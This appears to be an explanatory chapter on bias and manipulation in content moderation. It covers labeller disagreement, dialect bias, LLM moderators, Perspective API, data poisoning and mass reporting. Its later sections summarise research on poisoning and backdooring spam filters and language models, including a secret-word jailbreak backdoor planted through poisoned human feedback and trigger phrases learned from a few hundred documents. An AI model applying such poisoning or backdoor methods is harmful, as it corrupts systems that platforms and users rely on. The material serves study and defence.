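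The wording of a rule affects how much labellers' politics influence their decisions. Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation*, asked 468 American crowd workers to pick out political posts. The 1,149 posts came from accounts that Twitter had linked to a Russian disinformation campaign, some aimed at liberals, some at conservatives and some sharing news. Some workers answered only the question "Is this political?", and others applied Twitter's written policy. With the question alone, precision was 0.81 among Republicans, 0.72 among Democrats and 0.63 among everyone else. With the policy, it was 0.79, 0.78 and 0.81 respectively.

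The policy did less to narrow a second gap. Workers who used it correctly labelled 84% of the posts aimed at conservatives, but only 73% of those aimed at liberals. A label counted as correct if it matched the judgement of two members of the research team, who had applied a definition from political communication theory, so a worker with a different idea of politics would count as mistaken.

Someone also has to decide which rules exist. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) lists the categories of five commercial moderation services. Google's service has separate categories for religion, finance and health, which the other four lack, and OpenAI's divides self-harm into three categories.

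### Who labels, and whose answer survives

In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues tested how much people's lives affect what they call toxic. They recruited 17,280 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them comments from Twitter, Reddit and the anonymous forum 4chan, in sets of 20. Five people rated each of 107,620 comments from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The researchers then estimated the effect of each trait while holding the others constant.

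People who had been targets of toxic content had 1.48 times the odds of calling a comment toxic, and people who identified as LGBTQ+ had 1.64 times the odds. If a comparable person outside those groups had a 30% chance of calling a comment toxic, the chance would be about 39% for someone who had been targeted and 41% for someone who identified as LGBTQ+. Having seen other people targeted would lower the chance to 25%, possibly because people get used to abuse. Religion had the largest effect. People who called it very important had 1.84 times the odds of those who called it unimportant. Neither gender nor being conservative instead of liberal made a significant difference, so balancing a panel by gender and party would not have accounted for the differences that mattered most.

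In the same data, the median rating was "not at all toxic" for 53% of the comments, but all five raters agreed on only 28% of those. At least one rater saw some toxicity in each of the rest of those comments, which a label based on the median would hide. The researchers deliberately picked comments likely to divide people, so ordinary posts probably cause less disagreement.

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, looked for the beliefs behind such differences. They asked 641 Americans about their attitudes and had them rate 15 posts: five with swearing, five in African American English and five with prejudiced statements about Black people. Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the prejudiced posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. They also rated the posts in African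 American English as slightly more racist, with a correlation of 0.09. Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the dialect.

A second study, with 173 people and 571 posts, again linked racist beliefs to milder ratings of prejudiced posts. It also found that conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive. Both studies asked for personal opinions, and a prescriptive guide would leave less room for them. Such a guide may not be enough to prevent bias, because some datasets whose labellers followed detailed definitions are still biased against the dialect.

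Hiring experts may not solve the problem either. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* cites earlier work in which experts and crowd workers showed similar biases. It also reports that people who do not speak African American English are over-represented on Mechanical Turk.

### How filters extend labels to dialects

In the 2019 study, Sap and colleagues trained a filter on each of their two tweet collections and tested it on other tweets from the same collection. One filter labeled 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English associated with white Americans. The other filter, trained on the larger collection, wrongly labeled 26% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as abusive, compared with 4.5% of those in English associated with white Americans.

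These error rates are calculated as if the crowd workers' labels were correct. The filter often classified tweets as offensive when workers had judged them harmless, apparently because they resembled tweets the workers had labelled offensive. Rechecking the labels on the harmless tweets would not have prevented these errors. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) warns that a filter may learn to associate the dialect with abuse even from perfect labels.

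Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained filters on five Twitter datasets and found a bias against African American English in every one. A program had guessed each tweet's dialect from its words, so some guesses were probably wrong. But in a test on tweets from people who had stated their race, one filter was still 1.5 times as likely to call African American authors' tweets offensive.

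Newer systems have related problems. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open systems, ranging from a keyword list to two current multilingual moderation models, in eleven languages. The test cases included hateful and harmless sentences that share a word, such as a slur used as an attack in one and with affection in the other. In 51 of the 55 system-language combinations, the system separated hateful from harmless cases less reliably than an individual native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew.

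Sabadin and colleagues argue that filters should detect what a message does, such as asking a child to keep a secret, because such acts recur across languages. They have not yet tested a filter built that way, and two of the three researchers work for a company, Tuteliq. Their results still show why a platform should measure both wrongful removals and missed harmful messages for each group. A filter that works poorly in a language may flag very little of it, and would look fair if the platform counted only wrongful removals.

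### Language models as labellers and moderators

When a language model assigns labels or applies a policy, both the curator's and the model developer's choices influence the result. *xList-Hate* (2026) summarises research that traces people's biases to their backgrounds and group membership, and models' biases to their training data and the goals their developers trained them to meet.

Models also differ from one another. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven leading systems on content about 125 groups and found systematic differences in what they treated as harmful. The Annenberg School for Communication, where Fasching and Lelkes work, gives the example of a sentence that praises a group but names it with a slur. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a moderation service from Mistral treated the slur as harmful, while other systems gave more weight to the friendly meaning.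 A platform that changed supplier could therefore treat such sentences differently without anyone editing its policy. Developers have since replaced some of these models, so these differences may have changed.

Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, studied political bias in models assigned invented identities. Six models answered a political questionnaire in the roles of 200,000 fictional people. The researchers then had the models play the most politically extreme roles and judge whether text and memes were hateful. Overall accuracy barely changed, but some political roles made the models more likely to flag content. When playing a role, larger models agreed more with roles on the same political side and less with roles on the other. In a separate test on political content, the models tended to defend their role's side.

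Such a shift is easy to miss if accuracy is the only measure. Suppose two filters each make 200 mistakes on the same 1,000 posts. If one wrongly removes 150 left-wing posts and 50 right-wing ones, and the other does the reverse, both are 80% accurate.

The experiment shows that a short instruction can bias a model's moderation, but not which way a model leans without one. Civelli and colleagues cite research that traced models' political leanings to their training data, and other research in which those leanings shifted with small changes in phrasing. A platform would learn more about its model's leanings by having it moderate matched posts about opposing parties under the platform's own policy than by asking it about its politics.

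### Perspective API

Perspective API is the best-documented case of one set of labels spreading widely. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched the free service in 2017. A developer sent it a comment and got back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. According to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), Jigsaw trained the models behind it on millions of comments from sources such as the forums of *The New York Times*. If six out of ten raters called a comment toxic, its training label was 0.6.

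Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found that Jigsaw's public definition of a toxic comment didn't match its instructions to labellers. The public definition required a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion, while labellers could call a comment toxic if it met either condition. A rude remark that was unlikely to make people leave could therefore be labelled toxic in training but not meet the definition that users saw. Jigsaw did not document who the labellers were.

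The scores were also easy to misread. The training labels recorded the share of raters who found a comment toxic, but Jigsaw scaled the scores as if half of all comments were toxic, so a score of 0.9 did not mean that 90% of readers would object. When Kumar and colleagues looked at comments that Perspective scored above 0.9, their participants' median rating agreed with Perspective only about half the time. They also studied 100 comments that Perspective had rated far more toxic than people did. Most contained harmless swearing, such as "holy shit, you are perfect!", which scored 0.83.

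#### The biases researchers found

Early on, Jigsaw found in its own tests that Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". It published the finding and ran a public competition to reduce the problem, which Hartmann and colleagues call rare for a commercial provider. In the 2019 study, Sap and colleagues reported a toxicity score of 6% for "I saw him yesterday" and 95% for "I saw his ass yesterday", though the two mean the same in African American English. Another research team found that the accounts of many prominent drag queens scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

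Errors also varied by language. *Toxic Bias* (2023) found that Perspective rated German as more toxic than other languages, which could mislead anyone using it to compare countries. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive word that scored 0.10 in Hindi and 0.97 in English.

In their work on labellers' attitudes, Sap and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with different people's ratings. For prejudiced posts about Black people, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of participants who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with the ratings of those who scored low. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers called this part of their work a pilot. The result does not show that Perspective's labellers held racist beliefs. Without records of who the labellers were and what they were told, outsiders cannot tell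 whether any bias came from the labellers, the instructions or the comments.

#### From tool to standard

Perspective was free, fast and easy to use, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Each study that used it gave later researchers a reason to use it too, so they could compare results. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or examined it. In 50 of them, researchers used it to measure online discussion, in 29 to filter text for training language models, and in 61 to evaluate such models.

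Jigsaw retrained Perspective without giving users version numbers or a public list of changes. When other researchers rescored a popular set of test prompts, about 10,000 had moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark. Anyone comparing old results with new ones could have mistaken a change in Perspective for a change in the models.

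Some developers used Perspective both to remove toxic text from training data and to judge the finished model. If Perspective wrongly removed posts in African American English, the model would learn less of the dialect, and a test scored by Perspective would not reveal the loss. Some of the evidence about Perspective's errors also depends on Perspective, because Kumar and colleagues used its scores to choose which comments people would rate.

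Jigsaw will run Perspective until 31 December 2026 and will not offer direct help with moving to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Its reasons for closing it are advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone service. Hartmann and colleagues have saved scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so researchers can still study Perspective's past behaviour. They have also asked Jigsaw to release the models and labelling guidelines.

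Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to Perspective to publish its labelling process, give each version a permanent number and report results separately for every language. No classifier they examined both pins its versions and clearly states what it measures. Models that read a policy let users supply the definition, but users rarely keep careful records of changes to their prompts. Hartmann and colleagues also note that critics know so much about Perspective partly because Jigsaw published so much about it; competitors that disclose less may be worse.

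### The dispute over vetting

Critics of vetting object that it turns a few people's opinions into rules for everyone, and Perspective is a strong example. Its unnamed labellers influenced what publishers removed and what researchers counted as toxic. Quality checks can make this worse. If the forum's owners built a golden set from the Monday panel's answers, people who thought like the Tuesday panel would fail the test and lose the work. The remaining labellers would agree more often, and the owners might take that as a sign of better labels.

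Defenders reply that any filter has to apply some standard. If the forum skipped vetting and trained on user reports, the filter would reflect the opinions of whoever reported most often. With a vetted filter, the owners can at least publish the guide, record how the labellers voted and let members challenge the result. On this view, Perspective's main failure was poor documentation, because researchers could measure its biases but not trace where they came from.

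Disagreements over a label can come from a mistake or from a difference in values. If a rule bans posting home addresses and a labeller overlooks one, vetting corrects an error. But checking can't establish whether a call to close a church is "toxic". Someone has to make a value judgment, and describing the result as "accuracy" hides the fact that they made one.

The defenders are right that removing vetting would not remove opinion. But their argument for inspection works only if outsiders can see the records and get something changed, and Perspective's users could do neither. Hartmann and colleagues propose defining toxicity together with affected communities, and publishing both what auditors find and what the operator changes in response. They acknowledge that detailed records about labellers and the targets of abuse could compromise privacy by exposing people who are already at risk.

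### What the remedies can fix, and what they cost

#### Mixed panels

Thebault-Spieker and colleagues grouped workers into teams of two or three and labelled a post political if anyone on the team said it was. Politically mixed teams had more than twice the odds of labelling a post correctly. Across all teams using Twitter's policy, accuracy was 92% for posts aimed at liberals and 94% for those aimed at conservatives, which nearly closed the earlier gap.

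The study is weak evidence for mixed panels, partly because some of its other figures are hard to reconcile with this result. Recall fell from nearly 0.7 for individuals to about 0.4 for teams, although a team that needs only one "yes" should find at least as many political posts as any of its members. Teams of three were also more likely to be mixed than teams of two, so team size may explain some of the improvement. The participant numbers are inconsistent too, since 627 workers minus the 190 who refused consent leaves at most 437, not 468.

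Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, tested a different kind of mix by simulating moderator pools with Kumar and colleagues' data. They drew 20 people at a time and let one person decide whether to remove each comment. They measured how much the removals reduced the toxicity each group perceived. As the share of men in the pool rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%.

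A pool of moderators that matched the US population narrowed most of the gaps in protection between groups but did not close them all. Lesbian, gay and bisexual users got less protection than others until about 40% of the pool was lesbian, gay or bisexual, or about 70% when five moderators voted on each comment. With five moderators voting, Black users got less protection than white users until about 60% of the pool was Black, and a platform cannot give every small group a majority of the pool.

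These thresholds are less certain than they look because each comment had only about five ratings. The person who removed a comment was sometimes the only member of a small group who had rated it, so some of the apparent protection may come from people agreeing with themselves. The general pattern persisted when Chen and Lee used a model to predict missing decisions, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

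Mixed panels need more labels per post, and balancing them means collecting sensitive information about labellers. Balancing by race or gender may also leave a panel's views unbalanced, since racist beliefs predicted ratings much better than race did in the study of labellers' attitudes.

#### Labellers from targeted groups

People from a targeted group are more likely to recognise a reclaimed slur or a veiled insult. But they have to read abuse aimed at people like themselves, and Kumar and colleagues warned all their participants that the task might make them feel targeted. There may also be too few of them, and hiring only a handful can put too much weight on their personal views, because members of a group also disagree with one another.

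A cheaper option is to give existing labellers more context. Sap and colleagues tested this in 2019 on 1,351 tweets. Without extra information, workers said 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. The figure fell to 33.1% when the researchers told workers each tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to think about the author's likely race. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have answered more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of research, warns that such prompts can also feed labellers' hidden biases. The platform would also have to guess people's dialect or race from their posts.

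#### Models that keep disagreement

Soft labels record how many people disagreed but not who they were. *Jury Learning* (2022) presents a model that predicts how each labeller would judge a new comment. A moderator chooses the make-up of a jury, and the model combines its members' predicted votes. The forum's owners could choose a jury of three churchgoers and three people with no religion, without asking anyone to vote again.

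The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. These juries were more diverse than the original pool of labellers and changed 14% of the classifications. The model's average error in predicting individual labellers' ratings was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicted one combined answer.

This makes the choice of standard visible but still leaves it to the moderator, who could keep adjusting the jury until it gave the answer they wanted. The jurors are also simulated, so if only a few churchgoers labelled the original data, the model has little to learn from, however many churchgoers the moderator puts on the jury. The platform also has to keep each labeller's labels and background, which creates the same privacy risk as publishing records about them.

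#### Community-specific filters

Separate filters would let a support group and a political forum apply different rules. The simplest way to get this effect is to keep one filter and change its threshold for each community. When Kumar and colleagues set a threshold for each person, Perspective's accuracy at predicting which comments people wanted to avoid rose from 0.37 to 0.68. Thresholds for whole groups, such as age groups, improved it by about a fifth at best.

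The gain from personal thresholds is smaller than it sounds. The common threshold flagged many comments, though by the study's own figures, flagging none would have been right about 60% of the time. The researchers also picked each personal threshold using that person's ratings, so they may have partly fitted it to the same ratings they tested it on.

Changing a filter's threshold cannot change the order in which it ranks posts. If the filter gives a friendly use of a reclaimed slur 0.9 and a veiled insult 0.2, any threshold that catches the insult will also catch the friendly post. Fixing that requires new labels from the community, and a small community may not have enough people to provide them. Local control can also leave people unprotected. A forum whose members enjoy abusing outsiders could train a filter that allows the abuse. A filter that hides a threat only from its target still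 lets everyone else read it.

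## How false feedback changes what a filter learns

People who disagree about whether a post attacks a religion usually answer honestly, but other people give false feedback because they want the filter to make mistakes. A spammer wants it to let spam through, and a company may want it to block a rival's messages. The training program treats honest and false feedback alike, so anyone who can add examples or labels to the training data can change what the filter blocks without breaking into the platform's computers.

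### A word-count filter worked by hand

Many early spam filters judged a message by its words, and the arithmetic is short enough to do on paper. Suppose an engineer trains one on 100 spam messages and 100 legitimate ones. The word "invoice" occurs in 2 of the spam messages and 20 of the legitimate ones. Its likelihood ratio compares how common it is in each group:

$$\frac{2/100}{20/100}=0.10.$$

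A ratio below 1 is evidence that a message is legitimate, and a ratio above 1 is evidence that it is spam. Now somebody sends ten spam messages that contain "invoice". The owner of the mailbox correctly labels them as spam, and the filter trains on them. The word now occurs in 12 of 110 spam messages, and the ratio becomes

$$\frac{12/110}{20/100}\approx0.55.$$

The word "invoice" used to be ten times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. It is now less than twice as common, although the legitimate mail has not changed.

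The simplest filters of this kind multiply the ratios of all the words in a message, treating each word as a separate clue. Suppose "meeting" has the same counts as "invoice" and appears in the same ten planted messages. "Free" occurs in 40 of the original spam messages, 2 of the legitimate ones and none of the planted ones. If spam and legitimate mail are equally common, a customer's message containing all three words changes sides:

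| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ratio for "invoice" | 0.10 | 0.545 |
| Ratio for "meeting" | 0.10 | 0.545 |
| Ratio for "free" | 20 | 18.2 |
| Product | 0.2 | 5.4 |
| Probability of spam | 17% | 84% |

The amount of poison an attacker needs depends on how much honest evidence the filter already has about the same word. If the filter had trained on 10,000 messages of each kind in the original proportions, the same ten messages would only raise the ratio for "invoice" from 0.10 to 0.105. But if a small firm's name occurs in 2 of the 10,000 legitimate messages and in no spam, ten spam messages that mention it make the name five times as common in spam as in legitimate mail.

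### SpamBayes and two defences

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack on SpamBayes, a free filter of this kind with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes gave each word a score based on its counts in spam and legitimate mail, then combined the most informative scores into a message score between 0 and 1. By default, it classified messages scoring up to 0.15 as legitimate, those above 0.9 as spam and those in between as "unsure".

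Nelson and colleagues trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and added about 100 spam messages full of words common in ordinary mail. With this 1% of the training data under the attacker's control, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. They judged that most users would gain nothing by keeping such a filter on. That result would help a spammer, because people who switch off their filter see all the spam.

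The attack added far more text than the 1% figure suggests, because the planted messages were very long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as the rest of the training set. A check on message length might have caught them, though the researchers thought an attacker could adapt to such checks.

They also tested a narrower attack, meant to block a particular future message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The planted spam contained words that the attacker guessed would appear in the bid. With 300 planted messages added to an inbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of the words was enough to change how SpamBayes classified 60% of the 20 target messages.

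The first defence tested, Reject On Negative Impact, measures how much each message harms the filter. It trains a small filter on 20 messages, trains it again with the suspect message added, and compares the two on 50 other messages. It repeats this five times with different samples and rejects the suspect message if accuracy falls too far. In a small test, this caught every message from the broad attack and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack message reduced the filter's correct verdicts on legitimate mail by at least 6.8 on average, compared with 4.4 for the most harmful ordinary spam message.

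The method failed against the narrower attack. The attack messages harm the filtering of an email that has not arrived yet, so their effect may not show on the messages used for the test. The method also needs at least five extra rounds of training for each suspect message. A platform screening a million new examples would need at least five million small training runs, and each would take more computation with a large neural network.

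The second defence keeps the poisoned training data but changes the filter's thresholds. If an attack raises the scores of spam and legitimate mail together, a higher cut-off may still separate them. Nelson and colleagues trained a filter on half the data and used the other half to choose new thresholds. Afterwards SpamBayes never classified legitimate mail as spam, and it marked only a moderate amount as unsure. But it also marked almost all the spam as unsure, even when the attack made up only 1% of the inbox, so the user would still have had to sort the spam by hand.

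### Attempts on Gmail's filter

The attacks on SpamBayes took place in a laboratory, but spammers have also used false labels against a working filter. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), which draws on experience at Google, describes at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 to mislead Gmail's filter by marking huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Bursztein calls this model skewing, or polluting the training data so that the boundary between good and bad content moves in the attacker's favour.

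Falsely relabelling an existing message can do more damage than adding a new mislabelled one, because it lowers the count for one class as well as raising the count for the other. In the word-count filter, "free" started with a ratio of 20. If someone gets ten of the 40 spam messages containing it labelled as legitimate, the word occurs in 30 of 90 spam messages and 12 of 110 legitimate ones, and its ratio falls to about 3.1. Ten new messages with the same false label would have lowered it to about 3.7.

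Bursztein's account is good evidence that spammers repeatedly try to mislead filters with false reports, and on a large scale. It does not include the number of false reports or whether any of the attempts let more spam through, so it cannot show how easily such reports mislead a large platform's filter.

Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data any small group of users or internet addresses can supply, a simple way to screen by contributor. Bursztein also recommends running each new filter alongside the old one on the same traffic to see how much has changed, and refusing to launch a filter that fails on a golden set of known attacks and normal content.

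### When the usual tests miss the damage

The security company Kaspersky tested such checks by attacking its own mail filter. Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes a model that holds suspicious email back for a second scan. The model learns from the technical details of past messages, which the rest of the anti-spam system labels automatically. Kaspersky's engineers wanted to know whether spam made to resemble one company's mail could teach the model to hold back that company's real messages.

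The attack could work once the planted spam exceeded about 5% of the training data. If the model trained on 100 million messages, the attacker would have to send more than 5 million, which Kaspersky thought its monitoring would probably detect. The engineers then added a marker to the planted messages so that the filter would react to the marker and the company's details together. This method, which security researchers call a backdoor, needed only 0.1% of the data, or 100,000 messages out of 100 million.

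Precision and recall barely changed in either test. One company sends a tiny share of all email, so a filter can misjudge every message from it and still do well on average. The engineers had also put the same share of planted spam in the test data as in the training data, as would happen if both came from the same stream, so flagging that spam counted as correct. A golden set that people had collected separately would avoid this problem, but it would reveal the damage only if it included mail from the targeted company. Kaspersky also questioned how long such a set would stay current as email changed.

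Comparing the new filter with the old one worked better. The engineers used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far the whole spread of scores on legitimate mail had shifted between versions, then compared that shift with the usual differences between clean versions. This detected most of the attacks but missed a backdoor whose marker would appear only in mail sent long after release, because the filter behaved normally until then. Kaspersky concluded that someone would have to audit the training data to catch that kind of backdoor.

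Newer filters have the same weakness. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) made a current safety classifier flag up to 100% of a chosen kind of harmless message by poisoning 1% of its training data.

### Votes that train language models

Chatbot companies invite users to vote on answers and use some of the votes to train later versions. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that one person's votes may still influence a model when combined with everyone else's. The simulated attacker could only write prompts and vote on the model's own answers. The researchers mixed these votes with ordinary feedback, trained small open models on the result, and then asked the models questions without the attacker's prompts.

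In one test, 200 of 2,000 training examples came from an attacker promoting a false claim about an invented animal. The model went from choosing the claim over a correct alternative 5% of the time before training to 51% to 65% afterwards, depending on how the attacker had worded the prompts. In a test with false financial news, adding 100 poisoned examples to 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate at which the model chose the false story from 34% to 73%. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so someone checking only those would have missed the attack.

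The effect was weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. Even when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, it repeated the false claim about the animal in only 16% of answers. Insecure programming habits spread more easily, appearing in 60% of open-ended solutions. Under another common training method, Hillel and colleagues report 11% for multiple-choice answers and 5% for open-ended ones. They call this comparable to the main result, which seems to overstate the similarity. They did not test a live service, which might notice one account casting hundreds of similar votes.

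*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on human preferences seemed fairly robust in earlier work, where attackers had to poison at least 5% of the data to succeed. The review adds that a later study succeeded with as little as 1%.

#### Where the 5% comes from

The higher figure comes from *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023). They studied the usual two-stage process, in which a scoring model learns which answers people prefer and a chatbot then learns to produce answers that score well. Their attacker was a dishonest labeller who wanted the finished chatbot to answer any harmful request that contained a secret word. About 5% of the labels had to be false for this behaviour to survive both stages.

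Much less poisoned data was enough to corrupt the scoring model. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, its accuracy at recognising the more harmful answer fell from 75% to 44% when the secret word was present. Its accuracy on ordinary examples stayed about the same, even with 10% poisoned. A moderation filter resembles the scoring model more than the chatbot, since it also learns to score text from human judgements. The 5% figure therefore partly reflects the difficulty of corrupting a second stage that a filter doesn't have.

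The 1% figure comes from *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024), which had a different aim. The researchers tried to make a model mention a company or group favourably or unfavourably. They added 3,500 comparisons to a dataset of about 349,000 drawn from votes on the discussion site Reddit. Afterwards, the scoring model rated replies with the planted opinion above people's original choices about 90% of the time, up from 65%. Their attacker could write the planted replies, whereas Hillel and colleagues' attacker had to vote on whatever the model produced.

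Percentages also don't show how many examples each attack used. Rando and Tramèr's 5% was about 2,100 examples, fewer than Baumgärtner and colleagues' 1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the count mattered far more than the share. They trained language models of very different sizes from scratch, and 250 poisoned documents were enough to make each one produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, though 100 were not enough for any of them. The largest model had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this gave it no extra protection.

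This fits the example of the small firm's name. Clean data rarely contains a secret trigger phrase, so adding more of it does little to undo what the attacker taught the model. Hillel and colleagues similarly suggest that thousands of ordinary votes failed to cancel the poisoned ones because most of the ordinary votes were about other subjects.

#### Why the figures do not transfer to a moderation filter

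An attacker who wants a filter to accept a common insult has to outweigh all the honest labels on posts that contain it, and a large platform may have thousands. A new slang term or the name of a small organisation may appear in only a handful of labelled posts. The amount of false feedback an attacker needs could therefore vary widely between targets on the same platform, so neither 5% nor 100 votes works as a general threshold.

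The outcomes also differ, because Hillel and colleagues measured which of two statements a model picked, while a filter affects a post only if the post's score crosses a threshold. On a platform that sends posts to review at 0.80, raising a post's score from 0.10 to 0.50 changes nothing, but a rise of 0.05 is enough to send a post that starts at 0.75 to review.

The effect of false feedback also depends on how it enters the training data. In the experiments, every poisoned example went into training, but a platform may train on only some of its reports, or wait until a moderator has confirmed them, as LinkedIn did with harassment messages. However, a platform that retrains every week gives a patient attacker many chances. None of these studies tested user votes on a large platform's working moderation filter, so they show that small amounts of feedback can affect a filter, but not how much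 it would take on such a platform.

### Comments that reach a model's first training data

A language model that reads a written policy depends less on labelled posts, but outsiders can affect what it learned earlier. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, July 2026) estimates how often planted comments would reach pretraining data, the huge collection of text from which a language model first learns. The researchers found comments on 3.4% of the web pages they sampled. After allowing for text that extraction tools or quality filters would remove, they estimated a chance of about 0.13% that a comment planted on a random page would end up in the data.

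The researchers then trained models on text containing comments that favoured one company over another. When these comments made up 0.1% of the text, the largest model chose the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a model trained without them. After further training to follow instructions, the difference shrank to 2.6 points. Graf and colleagues simulated the comments instead of posting them on live sites, and they measured which company the models chose. No one has tested whether such comments could change how a model applies a hate speech rule.

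### False labels and misleading examples

A person who checks training data one item at a time can catch a false label. If a post threatening to burn down a house is labeled "harmless", anyone who knows the rule can see the mistake. A checker who opened the reported messages could also have corrected the false "not spam" reports sent to Gmail.

The planted messages in the SpamBayes and Kaspersky tests were correctly labeled as spam. The harm came from what the messages had in common, so a checker who compared each message with its label would have approved them. The SpamBayes messages might have looked strange because they were so long, but "spam" was still the only correct label for them.

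A moderation filter can learn a false association even from correct labels. Suppose most of the training posts that mention a town's mosque are threats against it. Moderators rightly label every threat as a violation, but the filter may learn to associate the mosque's name with violations and flag an invitation to its open day. This can happen without an attacker, as OpenAI found when its filter learned to associate the phrase "all immigrants" with hate.

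Researchers call planted examples with correct labels "clean-label" poisoning. The correct labels disguise the attack, but attackers usually need more data. In one case that Fendley and colleagues describe, an attack with false labels succeeded 90% of the time after poisoning 0.145% of the dataset, while a version with correct labels needed 1.5%, about ten times as much. *HalluProbe* (2026) also describes correctly labelled poison as stealthier but generally weaker.

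An attacker can also mislead a filter with only a few false labels by choosing them carefully. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who adds new comparisons may need a large number of them. It also cites later work in which reversing a small, well-chosen set of existing labels misled a model. If people can check only part of the data, they may catch more of these false labels by starting with the labels that affect the filter most than by checking at random.

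Many automatic defences look for labels that do not fit their examples, so they do little against poisoned data in which every label fits. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) concludes that most defences applied during training remain largely ineffective against such poisoning. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes poisoning that can survive checks of the whole dataset, and its tests include a defender who knows exactly how the attack works and what it targets.

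Looking for suspicious patterns across many examples has had some success. Fendley and colleagues describe a defence called DeBITE, which removes words that are unusually strongly associated with one label. It performed well against poisoned examples whose labels were correct. On a platform, however, some of the removed words would be slurs or other genuine signs of abuse, so a curator would have to decide which links between words and labels the filter should learn.

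A curator who finds a misleading link between a word and a label can add harmless examples, as OpenAI's engineers did. In the word-count filter, 20 more legitimate messages containing "invoice" would lower the word's ratio from 0.55 to 0.33. Deleting the ten planted messages would restore it to 0.10, but the curator would first have to recognise ten correctly labelled spam messages as the cause.

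## How groups of users turn reporting and rating tools against others

People who organise mass reporting get many accounts to report the same person or post, usually so that the platform will punish the target. Any change this makes to the filter is a side effect, whereas spammers who mark their own mail as "not spam" are trying to change it. Meisner (2023), in *The weaponization of platform governance*, interviewed social media creators who had been mass reported and were left with few ways to get help.

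### From a report to a penalty

Suppose 40 accounts report a cookery teacher's videos as hate speech. Some services act automatically once enough reports arrive, as Stack Exchange did after six spam flags. Others send the videos to a filter or a reviewer. A reviewer with a long queue may rush the decision and assume that 40 people would not complain without a reason. If the service removes a video, it may also record a violation against the teacher's account, and she can lose the account after several violations.

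#### Instagram and Facebook, 2020–2021

In *The Insta-mafia*, an investigation published by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch in early 2021, Kayser-Bril describes two groups that reported people in bulk. One was a group of a few dozen teenagers who, judging by their Arabic, lived mostly in Iraq and Saudi Arabia. They reported Instagram users for spam, impersonation or self-harm and boasted about the accounts they had knocked offline. A 16-year-old member said he then claimed suspended accounts as his own and sold them for $20 to $50.

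The investigators saw a Dutch teenager's username appear as a target in the group's chat. Emma, as they call her, had more than 20,000 followers. People had reported her five or six times in two years, and she had always recovered her account. Two days after she spoke to the investigators, her account disappeared again, and it was still missing in late January 2021.

The second group, in Pakistan, circulated lists of people to report, mostly for running a "fake account" or for "religious hatred". The investigators identified about 400 targets in 40 countries. Many were members of the Ahmadiyya movement in Islam, and others were Baloch and Pashtun separatists, LGBTQ+ advocates, atheists, journalists and feminists.

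This is good evidence that organised groups chose targets and took credit for suspensions, but weaker evidence about why Facebook, which owned Instagram, suspended any particular person. An atheist in Belfast who was on the Pakistani group's list said Facebook had blocked hundreds of his posts over seven years. He didn't know whether the group had ever reported him, because Facebook did not tell people about reports against them. A woman in Scotland lost a Facebook group called "Let Kashmir Decide" in September 2020. Facebook told her only that the group had violated the rules, and the investigators attributed its removal to mass reporting. They also asked 75 British Facebook users about their experiences, and 21 said the platform had blocked or suspended them, but the sample was not representative and some of the 21 may have broken a rule.

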